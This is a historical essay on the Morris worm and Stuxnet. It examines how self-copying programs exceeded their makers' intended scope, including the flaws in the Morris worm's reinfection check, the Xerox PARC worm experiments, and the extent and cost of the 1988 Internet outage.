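# Designed replicators that exceeded their makers' intended scope: the Morris worm and Stuxnet

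## Self-copying programs and the scope their makers intend

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other computers, where each copy can do the same. Worms are one kind of replicator, a thing that makes copies of itself that can make further copies. After releasing a worm, its maker has little control over where any one copy goes, and so must write most limits on its spread into the code beforehand. The Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, spread further or faster than their makers appear to have planned.

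Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide the link to Cornell. The Internet then joined about 60,000 computers, and the worm could run on two common types of them. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld his criminal conviction on appeal, Morris wanted to expose weak security with a program that would spread widely without drawing attention. But copies accumulated on the same machines much faster than he had expected, and many machines slowed to a standstill or crashed. The Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who analysed the program at the time, later estimated in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that the worm had disrupted less than 5 per cent of the network's machines, for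 less than a few days.

Stuxnet was a weapon aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered the instructions in programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery such as centrifuges, and hid the changes from the operators. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, cited participants in reporting that the United States ran the attacks under the code name Olympic Games. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Revealed* (2012), he named Israel as co-developer and wrote that the last attacks in the series temporarily put nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges out of action. But the worm also spread far beyond Natanz. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company's main analysis of the program, reported that about 100,000 computers were infected by the end of September 2010. About 60 per cent of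 them were in Iran, and the rest were spread across more than 150 countries.

Neither the Morris worm nor Stuxnet caused a catastrophe, but both raise the question of whether copying alone can cause large harm, since a program can multiply without having a purpose or understanding its surroundings. If it can, people cannot judge how dangerous a program is from its purpose. To use the two worms as evidence, we need to know what each maker intended and be fairly precise about how a program can depart from that intention.

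### Worms, viruses and payloads

Worms and viruses are usually defined by how they spread. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and send complete, working copies of itself to other computers. It defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until somebody runs the program it has joined. A worm's host is a computer on which a copy runs, and its payload is whatever part of it does something other than spread. Stuxnet's payload was the code that interfered with the controllers. Morris's program had no such payload; Spafford found no instructions in it that would explicitly damage a system.

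Some programs combine features of worms and viruses. Stuxnet could spread by itself across a local network, as a worm does. It also copied itself into the project files of Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program PLCs, and ran when somebody opened the project, which is much closer to how a virus behaves. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version, in circulation by November 2007, spread only through these project files.

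In 1988 people disagreed about whether to call the Morris program a virus or a worm. The press called it a virus, as did the US General Accounting Office (GAO) in its report on the incident. Eichin and Rochlis, two members of the MIT team that had analysed the program, made the most careful case for "virus" in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). A biological virus can reproduce only inside a host cell, so they looked for the equivalent of the cell in a computer network. They ruled out the network as a whole because the program had attacked particular machines on it. Individual computers seemed more promising. They ruled out stored programs because the code had not modified any. They settled on processes, or running programs, because the code got in through a background process on the target machine and tricked it into starting a new process, which continued the infection. They argued against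 "worm" because a worm has segments, and the copies of this program were not connected to one another.

Spafford answered that computer professionals should not need an advanced degree in biology to understand their own vocabulary, and that "host" already had a settled meaning among them. He also accused Eichin and Rochlis of treating the entire Internet as the host, which is unfair because the February 1989 version of their paper considers that reading and rejects it. His argument about harm was stronger. Some people wanted to keep "worm" for harmless programs and call this one a virus because it was destructive. Spafford pointed out that observers could not agree on whether it had been destructive, and that intent and effect are often hard to judge, so neither is a good basis for a name. His usage has the practical advantage that "worm" can describe a useful program or a hostile one without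 implying what its maker wanted.

### Intended scope and the limits that enforce it

A replicator's intended scope is the hosts, number of copies, duration and effects that its maker meant it to have. The Second Circuit's account of Morris's plan covers all four. He wanted the worm on computers across the network, with only one copy on each, so the program checked for existing copies. A copy would die when its computer shut down, which the court thought happened every week or two. This limited how long each copy lasted but not how long the infection lasted, since a surviving copy elsewhere could infect the machine again after it restarted. Morris also meant the worm to take so little computing time that ordinary users would not notice it.

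Compared with that plan, the failure of November 1988 looks rather specific. Morris got the wide spread he wanted, but the worm made more copies of itself on each machine than he intended, and so affected users more than he intended. With Stuxnet, the dispute is over the range of hosts. It helps to ask which of the four went wrong in any such program, because a rule that protects one may not protect the others.

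A spread limit is a rule in the code that restricts where, how often or how long the program copies itself. Stuxnet had one for USB keys. Symantec found that the worm deleted itself from a key after the third infection. An effect limit restricts where the payload acts. Stuxnet also had one of these, since it checked for the "fingerprint" of one particular industrial system before it changed a controller's code. A worm with a strict effect limit and a loose spread limit can infect a hundred thousand computers and sabotage none of them. A worm without a payload has nothing for an effect limit to restrict, and any effect it has on its hosts comes from copying itself and running.

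A local limit is a rule that each copy applies to itself or its neighbours without counting the whole population. Stuxnet's limit of three computers per USB key is local, and such a limit can be weak. If every newly infected computer passed the worm to one new key, and every key infected its permitted three computers, new infections would triple at each step. Starting from one computer, the tenth step alone would add 59,049 infections without any key exceeding its limit.

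A total limit is a bound on the whole population of copies. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a working example from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where researchers experimented with worms on their office network around 1980. A separate "worm watcher" program monitored the network and could shrink a worm, or shut it down, if it grew beyond a certain size. Such a limit requires information about every copy to reach one place, which is much harder to arrange for a worm that hides on other people's machines than for one on an office network. Stuxnet did report to servers that its makers controlled, but only from computers connected to the Internet, and the computers that mattered most to the attack were unlikely to be connected.

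### Escape, misuse and reckless release

A replicator escapes when it goes beyond what its maker intended. Two other situations can look like escape to an observer but call for different remedies.

In misuse, someone other than the maker redirects the program. The teams at MIT and Berkeley that took Morris's worm apart worried about this. They kept their reconstructed source code private because they thought someone could easily alter it and, as Eichin and Rochlis put it, "release a damaging mutated strain". A government workshop on 8 November 1988 came to the same decision. Spafford thought secrecy could help only temporarily, and by 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions. If someone had released a destructive variant, the damage would have been that person's work, regardless of how well Morris had limited his own worm.

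The other is reckless release, where the maker foresees the excess and accepts it. Cornell's internal commission came close to accusing Morris of this. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) quotes its finding of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. Yet the commission also wrote that Morris had ignored those consequences, and suggested that he may have been too absorbed in his creation to think about its purpose or effects. Someone who hasn't thought about the effects hasn't foreseen them, so the commission's account fits a careless escape better than a reckless release as defined here, although "reckless" in ordinary speech covers both.

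Symantec's dossier on Stuxnet describes the infections outside the target as "unintentional side-effects" of the way the worm spread. But it also allows that the attackers may have considered the collateral damage a necessity, since a self-copying program was perhaps the only way to reach computers with no network connection. If the attackers did reason like that, they accepted the outside infections in advance, and it would be wrong to call those infections an escape.

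### How anyone can tell what a maker intended

All of these categories depend on what the maker intended, and makers of worms have good reasons to keep quiet. Investigators have to infer that intent from the code, records of where the program went, and what people say about it, and these sources sometimes conflict.

Code is the most solid evidence of what a maker intended, but it still leaves a lot open. In 1988 Spafford concluded from the code alone that the worm was "benign in intent", assuming that only one version existed, because it wrote nothing to disk beyond what it needed to install itself and sent no data back to its maker. In his later paper, written before the trial, he was more cautious. He still noted the absence of destructive commands, which Morris could easily have added. But the program also had no mechanism to halt its spread, and starting it took a complicated string of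 arguments, so Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had released it by accident or had meant it to stay in a small area. He now wrote that the motive could not be determined from the code. For example, the part of the worm that fetched the rest of it could transfer up to twenty files but was used for only three. Morris may have planned a larger version with more harmful files, or he may have just picked a round number.

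Testimony can fill such gaps, though it comes from interested people and often comes late. On his lawyer's advice, Morris declined to speak to the Cornell commission, which had to guess at his motives. The appeal ruling, which followed a jury trial, gives a fuller account of his plan. His conviction does not show that he intended the damage, because the Second Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. His conduct on the night is probably better evidence. When he saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. Someone who wanted to clog the network would have had little reason to do that.

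Stuxnet's infection records are unusually detailed because each copy stored a time stamp and some details of the computer at every new infection, so every recovered sample contains the history of its own route. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error that let the worm out of Natanz, and in an interview for WGBH's *Obama's secret wars against America's threats* (2012) he said that it had "escaped like a zoo animal". The control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013) listed the escape through a programming error among the common misconceptions about Stuxnet. Ten starting points in five organisations also fit poorly with the account that one engineer's computer carried the worm out of one plant. Even so, the route of an infection is only indirect evidence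 of what the attackers wanted or were willing to tolerate.

### A test case: the worms at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp's worms are a good test of these definitions because they were useful and ran with the cooperation of the people whose machines they occupied, yet at least one still got out of control. Before these worms, in the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, and a later version sometimes copied itself as it went. Its companion, Reaper, searched for the copies and logged them out. But the PARC programs were the first to be called worms, a name the researchers took from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

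PARC had more than a hundred Alto computers on one local network, and at night most of them only ran memory tests. Shoch and Hupp saw them as a single machine with a hundred processors and no program to run. Their worm was a computation spread over several Altos, each running a copy called a segment. To grow, a segment queried one machine after another until one replied that it was idle. The segment then sent that machine a request to restart over the network and load the worm's program. It could not force its way in. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy and a list of the other segments. The segments exchanged regular status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others removed it from the list and assigned one segment to find a replacement.

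The researchers built several applications on this machinery. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people, with the list of calls stored in every segment so that the calls would still be made if one computer failed. Others computed frames of animation in parallel or tested the network connections between pairs of machines, with as many as 120 Altos taking part.

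The researchers intended a worm to use only idle machines, in a set number that was often just three or four, and to give each machine back when it had finished. In one test version, each segment also shut itself down after a random interval. To protect people's disks, the researchers left the software that operates a disk drive out of the worms, so that even a faulty copy would have been unable to damage a disk. They never found a worm that had tried to write on a local disk.

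One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test the control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, it briefly ran its memory test before the worm loaded its program and crashed it again. Some of the machines that might still have been running segments were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp never established the cause for certain. They guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly on a new one, so the surviving segments kept detecting that one was missing and kept trying to add another machine.

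If that guess is right, the worm may never have exceeded its set number of working segments. The limit counted only live segments, so it did not restrict how many machines the worm could crash. The restriction to idle machines also held, but it did not help because nearly every machine was idle at night.

The researchers also worked out how a worm could exceed its intended size. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable, and someone temporarily disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each, occupying four machines instead of two. Every segment has followed the rule correctly, but each can enforce the limit on the total only from its own list, so the limit holds only while messages get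 through.

The overnight failure was an escape by the definitions above, because nobody had redirected the worm and its makers had not accepted the risk of crashing a building full of computers. They had half expected trouble. Out of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern", they had given the worms an emergency stop, a special packet sent from an independent control program that would stop every running segment. They sent it and all the copying stopped, but about a hundred Altos remained crashed. No one could restart them over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each one.

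Afterwards the researchers had the segments exchange more information, made a segment destroy itself if it kept failing to receive reports, and added the worm watcher. After this test period, they wrote, the worms ran without a fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. The remedy suited these worms because all the machines were on a network the researchers could monitor and every copy contained the code that responded to the stop packet. Morris's worm had no such code, so when he and his friend tried to stop it, they could only write to the people who ran the infected machines, and the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

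## Limits on the number of copies: the Morris worm's reinfection check

Morris had no way to stop his worm from outside, so he relied on a rule in its code to limit the number of copies. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two had to quit. This reinfection check limited only the number of copies on each machine, so even if it had worked perfectly, the worm would still have spread to every machine it could enter. In practice, copies piled up on many machines within an hour or two. The programmers who took the worm apart found several flaws besides the one people usually blame, a badly chosen number, one in seven. The usual account of that number is also slightly wrong.

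### How the worm reached a new machine

The worm had four ways into a computer. Two used flaws in network services: finger, which gave out information about a computer's users, and sendmail, which delivered mail. The worm also guessed passwords, and when it found one, it tried the same password on other machines where that user might have an account. The fourth way was through trusted logins, which let users of one computer into another without a password. In each case, the attacking copy first sent across a short program, 99 lines long according to Donn Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*. This program fetched the rest of the worm, and the target machine assembled the parts and started a new copy.

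Each copy kept a list of machines to attack and marked the ones it had infected so that it would not attack them again. But new copies did not inherit those marks, and Seeley noted that a copy's children constantly tried to reinfect their parent's machine and each other's. The worm also did not check whether a target already had a copy before sending a new one. Reinfection was therefore constant, and limiting the number of copies depended on what each new copy did after it arrived.

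### The check, step by step

A new copy ran the check only after it had tried to infect at least one other machine, so even a copy that the check selected to quit had already had a chance to reproduce.

The new copy then skipped the check at random, with a probability of one in seven. Otherwise it tried to connect to a particular port, a numbered channel for network connections, on its own machine. Any copy already taking part in the check would be listening there. If nothing answered, the new copy took over the port and listened for later copies.

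If something did answer, the two programs exchanged fixed numbers to confirm that both were copies of the worm. Each then sent the other a random number, and both added the two numbers. If the sum was even, the newcomer had to quit. If it was odd, the listener had to quit, and the newcomer tried to take its place on the port. Spafford describes the rule this way, as do Eichin and Rochlis. Seeley says an odd sum removed the newcomer, but the two outcomes are equally likely, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the number of copies.

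In principle, the reinfection check limits a machine to one copy of the worm. Suppose one copy is listening on a machine and ten more arrive, well spaced in time, and none of them skips the check. Each new copy finds the one that is listening, one of the two quits, and one copy remains after the tenth arrival.

### How copies got past the check

A copy selected by the one-in-seven chance became what the analysts called immortal, meaning that it never again took part in the procedure for removing duplicates, so that procedure could not remove it. It also never listened on the port, so later copies could not detect it. If the first copy on a machine was immortal, the second ran as though the machine were clean.

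Errors had the same effect as the draw. Spafford found that if anything went wrong during the exchange, the copy abandoned the procedure and kept running, and no later copy could challenge it. Morris could have made a copy quit whenever the check failed to give a clear answer. He would have lost some copies he wanted to keep, but errors would have reduced the population instead of increasing it.

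Eichin and Rochlis described how the check could fail in ordinary circumstances. If several copies reached a clean machine at about the same time, they all found no listener and tried to take over the port. Only one could succeed, and the rest became immortal. The check could also fail if several copies reached a machine that already had a listener. When the first of them won the toss, the losing listener closed its connections to the others, and they carried on running too. Eichin and Rochlis put the window for these near-simultaneous arrivals at 5 to 20 seconds in most cases, and sometimes longer.

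During the exchange, a newcomer waited up to 300 seconds for the listener's first reply, but then allowed only ten seconds for the random number to come back. A heavily loaded computer could easily miss that deadline, particularly if it was busy assembling another copy. Every immortal copy added to the load and made further errors more likely, so the check became less reliable as copies accumulated. Spafford also found two password-guessing routines that ran for long stretches without pausing to answer newcomers, one of them because of a programming mistake. These routines must have made the delays worse.

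Even when the exchange went smoothly, the losing copy only set a flag to quit later. The flag took effect at the end of a pass through the worm's main loop, and only after the copy had collected its lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and then tried ten words from its built-in dictionary on every account. Until then, it kept attacking other machines.

One defence tried in November 1988 shows how little the flag achieved. Somebody suggested altering the system's software libraries so that every new copy would start with the flag already set. The change was easy, but according to Eichin and Rochlis it "did almost nothing to stop the virus". Each copy was due to quit from the moment it arrived, but it still had time to infect other machines first.

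The last flaw was slower to take effect. After 12 hours, a copy cleared its record of which machines it had infected and which it had failed to infect. Seeley thought this was meant to let the worm start again if, for example, networks had been down. But clearing the successes too meant that a single copy could reinfect the same machines every 12 hours. This cannot explain the first night, when machines were overloaded long before any copy was 12 hours old. It would have mattered a great deal if people had left the worm running for days.

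Nobody measured how much each flaw contributed. Eichin and Rochlis built a test that ran the checking and listening code on its own, and concluded that the code allowed multiple infections, probably more often than Morris intended. Seeley was interested in simulating the whole procedure, partly because he could not tell what Morris had designed it to do. He wrote that it clearly did not prevent overload, but seemed to pace the infection so that early copies might escape notice.

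### The seventh "yes"

The best-known account of the reinfection check comes from the Second Circuit's appeal ruling. According to the ruling, the worm queried each computer for an existing copy and normally copied itself only if the answer was "no". But Morris worried that programmers would make their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. Later retellings repeat this account, including eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), which cites court documents and calls the one-in-seven ratio "a fatal design flaw".

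All three analyses agree, however, that the code made the one-in-seven draw at the very start of the check, before the copy had tried to contact anything. A copy that drew the one in seven never checked for another copy, so it had no positive result to override. Each copy made its own random draw rather than counting up to seven, so a machine might receive three immortal copies in a row or none in twenty arrivals.

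On a machine where a copy is already listening for others, the order of the check and the random draw doesn't affect the long-run numbers, because one arrival in seven stays for good either way. The order does matter on a clean machine. In the court's version, the first copy to arrive finds no other copy and behaves normally, so the next one can detect it. In the code, one first arrival in seven is immortal and undetectable, so the machine can acquire a second copy without either copy detecting the other.

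The ruling also leaves out the load that a refused infection put on a machine. The new copy checked for an existing one only after the machine had received the files, assembled them and started the program. If the new copy lost the toss, it still had to do its password guessing before it quit. A machine that correctly got rid of six copies out of seven therefore carried the load of all seven for a while.

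I would not throw out the court's account entirely.

The ruling in United States v. Morris explains that Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a machine for an existing copy, which fits the code well enough. But no change to his one-in-seven ratio would have fixed the worm, though a reader of the ruling could easily conclude otherwise. Errors would still have made some copies immortal, and copies that lost the reinfection check would still have gone on infecting other machines.

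### Growth on local networks

Spafford's report is inconsistent about whether the worm's fallback routine could infect machines on its own local network. In describing the main loop, he says that a copy used this routine when it failed to infect anything by its preferred routes. Once all the known gateways (the machines that connect one network to another) were infected, this would happen on every pass, and he thought it could produce exponential growth. But in a footnote to a different routine, he says that a bug kept the worm from infecting any local machines this way. The fallback relied on a second routine that gave up immediately if its target was on a directly connected network, and the fallback supplied only such targets.

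Eichin and Rochlis support the footnote in the appendix to their paper. They found the same early exit and concluded that the fallback could not succeed. The fallback would have attacked randomly generated addresses, but they never saw the worm do this when they ran it on a test network. Seeley noticed the same apparent bug, but said he might have misread the code.

So the worm did spread locally, but not by the mechanism Spafford described. It also collected the names of other machines from its host's system files, and Seeley thought these would cover all or nearly all of the local machines. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm got into one workstation through a weak password and spread to every machine in the centre. The staff tried for some time to remove it but could not, because their machines kept reinfecting each other.

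### How fast immortal copies accumulate

One in seven was a poor choice because immortal copies would build up quickly. If 70 new copies arrive on a machine that already has one, about ten of them will be immortal. Seventy is a realistic number, since on one machine at Utah, failed or slow installations left behind 86 sets of the worm's files in five and a half hours. After only five arrivals, the chance that at least one is immortal is 54 per cent.

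New copies arrived from existing ones, so arrivals sped up as the number of copies grew, and immortal copies built up faster and faster. Eichin and Rochlis thought a machine with several copies might spread the worm in proportion to their number. Each copy shuffled its list of targets differently, and the copies spent much of their time waiting, so they could share a machine without slowing each other down much.

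Suppose, then, that each immortal copy places *a* new copies an hour on machines that are already infected, and that one in seven of these becomes immortal. If *N* is the number of immortal copies, it grows at a rate of

d*N*/d*t* = (*a*/7)*N*

and so doubles every (7 ln 2)/*a* hours, or about 4.85/*a*. With *a* = 5, it doubles roughly once an hour. The worm could probably manage more than that on an unburdened machine. A pass through the main loop took about three minutes, and the copy stopped attacking machines on its list after its first success in each pass, which allows up to about 20 new copies an hour by that route.

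The obvious remedy is to make immortality rarer. The table gives the doubling time for three ratios.

| Share of arrivals that become immortal | *a* = 1 | *a* = 5 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 4.9 hours | 58 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 70 | 2 days | 9.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 700 | 20 days | 4 days | 1 day |

Changing one in seven to one in seventy makes each doubling take ten times as long, but the growth is still exponential, so without intervention the worm would eventually have reached the same numbers. The delay could have been valuable in 1988, because within 12 hours of the worm's discovery, programmers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it. With *a* = 5, the immortal population would grow more than 5,000-fold in 12 hours at one in seven, if the machines could hold that many copies, and less than two and a half times at one in seventy.

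Morris was counting on shutdowns to remove copies, and the court thought this would have worked if he had estimated the reinfection rate correctly. In the same model, suppose shutdowns remove copies at random, after a week (168 hours) on average. The immortal population can then avoid growing only if *a*/7 is at most 1/168, so *a* can be at most 1/24, or one new copy a day from each existing one. With *a* = 5, the ratio would have had to be about one in 840 instead of one in seven.

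Late quitting could have sustained the growth without any immortal copies. Even if the one-in-seven rule had not existed and every exchange had gone smoothly, each arrival on an infected machine would have left a surplus copy running until the loser quit. If that took *T* hours on average and each copy placed *a* new copies an hour, the surplus copy would place *aT* more, each creating another surplus copy. The surplus grows once *aT* exceeds one. With *a* = 5, the threshold is 12 minutes, or about four passes through the main loop. Seeley wrote that a losing copy would not exit until it had been through the loop several times, but a listener that had already tried its ten words could leave at the end of its current pass, so the average might have fallen on either side of the threshold.

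These calculations treat *a* as constant, though it must have changed as the infection went on. They also ignore the many early attacks that landed on clean machines. Later, copies ran short of targets, because each one attacked a given machine successfully only once before the 12-hour clearing. A copy that had found 30 vulnerable machines could average at most two and a half new copies an hour over that period. Overloaded machines also ran every copy more slowly. These effects would all reduce growth below the formula's prediction at some stage, while the immortal copies created by errors would increase it.

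Seeley's records from the main computer science machine at Utah give some idea of the real speed. The machine's load average, the average number of programs running or waiting to run over the previous minute, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after infection, 7 after 52 minutes and 16 after 72 minutes. Between the first and last of those readings it doubled about every 24 minutes, which would require *a* to be about 12 in the formula. The comparison is rough because the load average also includes losing copies that had not yet quit and the work of assembling new arrivals, and it leaves out idle copies.

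About an hour and a half after the infection began, an administrator killed all the worms on the machine. Twenty-one minutes later the load was 27, higher than before. The new copies must have come from other machines, where the worm had been multiplying.

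## Harm without a harmful payload: the outage of November 1988

The copies that kept overloading the Utah machine were only looking for other computers, guessing passwords and sending out more copies. The harm was a side effect of propagation, meaning that a replicator can cause it just by copying itself and running, without a payload or any destructive command. The severity of such harm depends on how many copies there are and what they use up.

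At first nobody could be sure that the worm had no payload. Spafford recalled a common fear that, while people looked for a cure, the worm was altering system files or destroying information in a way they could not readily detect. At MIT, the graduate student Tim Shepard and Jim Fulton of the X Consortium, a software group, checked one machine with a file scanner that Shepard had extended to report low-level modification times. By 1 p.m. on Thursday 3 November, they had verified that the worm had not modified any files on that machine.

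The MIT team finished reconstructing the worm's code early on Friday. Before a press conference at noon, Eichin and Rochlis and their colleagues could report that the program had not destroyed data or tried to. By reading the code, they also ruled out a time bomb (destructive code set to run at a later date), which they could not have done by watching infected machines for two days. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) adds that the worm did not intercept private mail or reveal passwords.

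The worm could disable a machine without taking control of it, because even an ordinary user can exhaust a computer by starting enough programs. A guessed password gave the worm only the rights of the user it belonged to, though an administrator's password would have given it more. The copies that entered MIT machines through the finger service ran under the user name "nobody", which normally carries very few rights.

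### How the copies disabled machines

Spafford described machines running so many copies of the worm that they could do no other work. Some failed completely when they ran out of swap space, the part of a disk that a computer uses when its memory is full. On others, the copies filled the process table, the operating system's fixed-size list of running programs. Once that table is full, nobody can start another program, including one to find and kill the worms.

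According to Spafford, a gateway's load average was usually below 10 outside working hours. At Georgia Tech it climbed past 30, and Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. At MIT, the student Richard Basch investigated a machine that was reporting another full system table. The load was so high that he got only one line of output from a diagnostic command before he gave up.

Clifford Stoll, a Harvard astronomer known for tracking computer intruders, described the same symptom in *Virus on the Arpanet* (Stoll, 1988), a message he wrote at 3:45 a.m. on Thursday. He reported "hundreds or thousands of jobs" starting on a machine until it stopped responding. He warned readers that he was tired and that they should not believe everything he wrote, so the upper figure may be imprecise.

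The worm also put a load on machines it could not infect, though usually a small one. The University of Pennsylvania had no susceptible machines, and its logs later showed 210 attempts in 12 hours, or about one every three and a half minutes, which any working computer could handle. The load was heavier on some of the network's gateways. At 4:51 a.m. Chris Hanson of MIT's AI Laboratory reported that infected machines had been trying to connect to several gateways every second or two for hours.

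### How the response widened the outage

Disconnecting a computer protected it from new copies, but it also cut its users off from the network. Staff at MIT's Media Lab, one of the first places to disconnect, shut down mail and isolated the lab from the campus network late on Wednesday night. At 3:10 a.m. Pascal Chesnais posted a notice that the lab would exchange no outside mail until there was a cure that people could share by some other means.

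Many of the machines that lost their connections were uninfected. SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 computers in one of its centres and found that between a third and a half were infected, so at least 60 were not. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, two graduate students began powering off network equipment at about 8 a.m. This drew complaints from people whose computers did not run Unix and so could not be infected. About three hours later the students turned the equipment back on and unplugged the Unix machines instead. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, for almost 24 hours.

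The worm's copying caused these shutdowns only indirectly, because people chose them, reasonably so when they didn't yet know whether the program was destroying data. A worm with no payload can therefore do some of the same harm as a destructive one for as long as its victims can't tell the difference. Spafford found that doubts about security kept some sites disconnected for more than three weeks, long after programmers had read the code. The shutdowns also mean that even an accurate count of infected machines would miss many of the people who lost service.

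Isolation also slowed repairs. GAO judged it effective in the short run but found that it impeded communication about fixes. A warning that Spafford posted at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that night. MIT and Berkeley, where much of the analysis took place, never cut their outside connections.

### The warning at 3:34 a.m.

Morris's own warning took much longer. Andy Sudduth, a member of Harvard's computing staff, told the Cornell commission that Morris first called at about 11 p.m. on Wednesday and admitted to Paul Graham, a friend at Harvard, that he had released the worm. After two more calls, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list at 3:34 a.m. It gave three steps for stopping the worm and ended, "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax."

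Eichin and Rochlis traced the warning's route through Brown University to a mail relay, which it reached at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday. According to the time stamps they printed, the computer that ran the mailing list received it at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, which was 2:23 a.m. on Saturday in the east. The relay had apparently held it for nearly 47 hours. MIT received it about three and a half hours later. Eichin and Rochlis gave the two delays as 20 hours and six hours. They seem to have overlooked a change of date and a change of time zone. By the time the warning got out, most sites had already removed the worm.

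The anonymous warning could have helped a great deal if it had arrived promptly. Berkeley's programmers posted their first fixes just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, but they did not yet know that the worm could also enter through finger, a flaw the warning covered. Someone at Berkeley worked it out at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. The first detailed public description came at about 7:20 that evening, almost 16 hours after Sudduth sent the warning. In the meantime, machines at Purdue with repaired mail software caught the worm again. Still, administrators might well have ignored an anonymous note from an obviously false address.

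Spafford blamed the delay on network and machine loads, and the Second Circuit blamed it on a clogged route. If they were right, the worm's side effects helped delay the remedy. Morris could have telephoned instead, since the phones still worked and the teams at MIT and Berkeley were using them. The Cornell commission found that he made "only minimal efforts" to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it, according to the Cornell Chronicle's list of findings, reproduced in comer's Usenet posting *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989).

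### How many machines the worm infected

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the roughly 60,000 on the Internet. The total of 60,000 is fairly well supported. Spafford took it from a presentation at a meeting of network engineers in October 1988, and GAO reported that a network database listed about 20,000 host computers in early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989.

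The 10 per cent figure came from a television interview. On Thursday night a crew from a Boston station interviewed two of MIT's computing managers, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were working with Schiller that night, called this rate "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that the same rate across the whole Internet would mean as many as 6,000 infected machines. Others turned this rough upper figure into a minimum and wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

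GAO gave the same derivation and pointed out that other sites did not have MIT's proportion of vulnerable machines. Reports from individual sites show that infection rates varied too much for any one university to represent the whole network. Pennsylvania had no infections, while a message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and mentioned about 2,500 of them.

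A Harvard researcher who queried users over the Internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. This estimate at least drew on more than one site, but GAO does not report how many people replied or how the researcher accounted for those who did not. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 per cent also implies fewer than 3,000 machines. But if the Stanford message is right, one university alone had more than 1,250, so the bottom of the Harvard range is too low.

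Better records are unlikely to turn up. No organisation was responsible for counting, and the worm deleted its files from the disk once it had read them into memory, so restarting a computer removed most of the evidence along with the worm. Logs were also incomplete. The MIT machine where the worm may have started had been sending its system log to a computer that was down. The Cornell commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and said only that the number was "surely in the thousands", which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

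### What the outage cost

Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Cornell commission dismissed the highest, from John McAfee's Computer Virus Industry Association, as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* preferred Spafford's figure of $200,000, which it said most knowledgeable observers accepted.

| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
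| $200 to over $53,000 | Each installation | Second Circuit |
| $72,500 | NASA's Ames Research Center | The centre's own estimate, in GAO |
| $100,000 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | The laboratory's own estimate, in GAO |
| $200,000 | All sites | Spafford, in Virus Bulletin |
| $100,000 to $10 million | All sites | The Harvard researcher, in GAO |
| $96 million | All sites | Computer Virus Industry Association, in Virus Bulletin |

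These figures are inconsistent. The Ames and Livermore losses alone add up to $172,500, which is above the low end of the Harvard range. That would leave only $27,500 of Spafford's $200,000 total for every other site, including MIT, Berkeley and Purdue, where people worked on the problem for days. Either the two laboratories overstated their losses or Spafford's total is too low. Each laboratory's figure also exceeds the top of the court's range for a single installation, though the court gave that top as "more than" $53,000. The $96 million estimate, spread over 6,000 machines, comes to $16,000 each, which is high for an infection that a restart could clear.

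Most of the cost at Ames and Livermore was staff time, and it is hard to say how much of that to count, because some of it was spent closing security flaws that the sites needed to close anyway. But GAO's figures for the two laboratories leave out most of what researchers lost when they could not use their computers. Based on these records, a total between several hundred thousand dollars and a few million seems most plausible, but no one collected the data needed to narrow that range.

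The outage was short. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that the worm was removed from most computers 48 to 72 hours after it appeared. GAO found no lasting damage and no effect on classified or operational military systems. A few copies survived, and network monitors recorded their attempts to infect other machines until early December.

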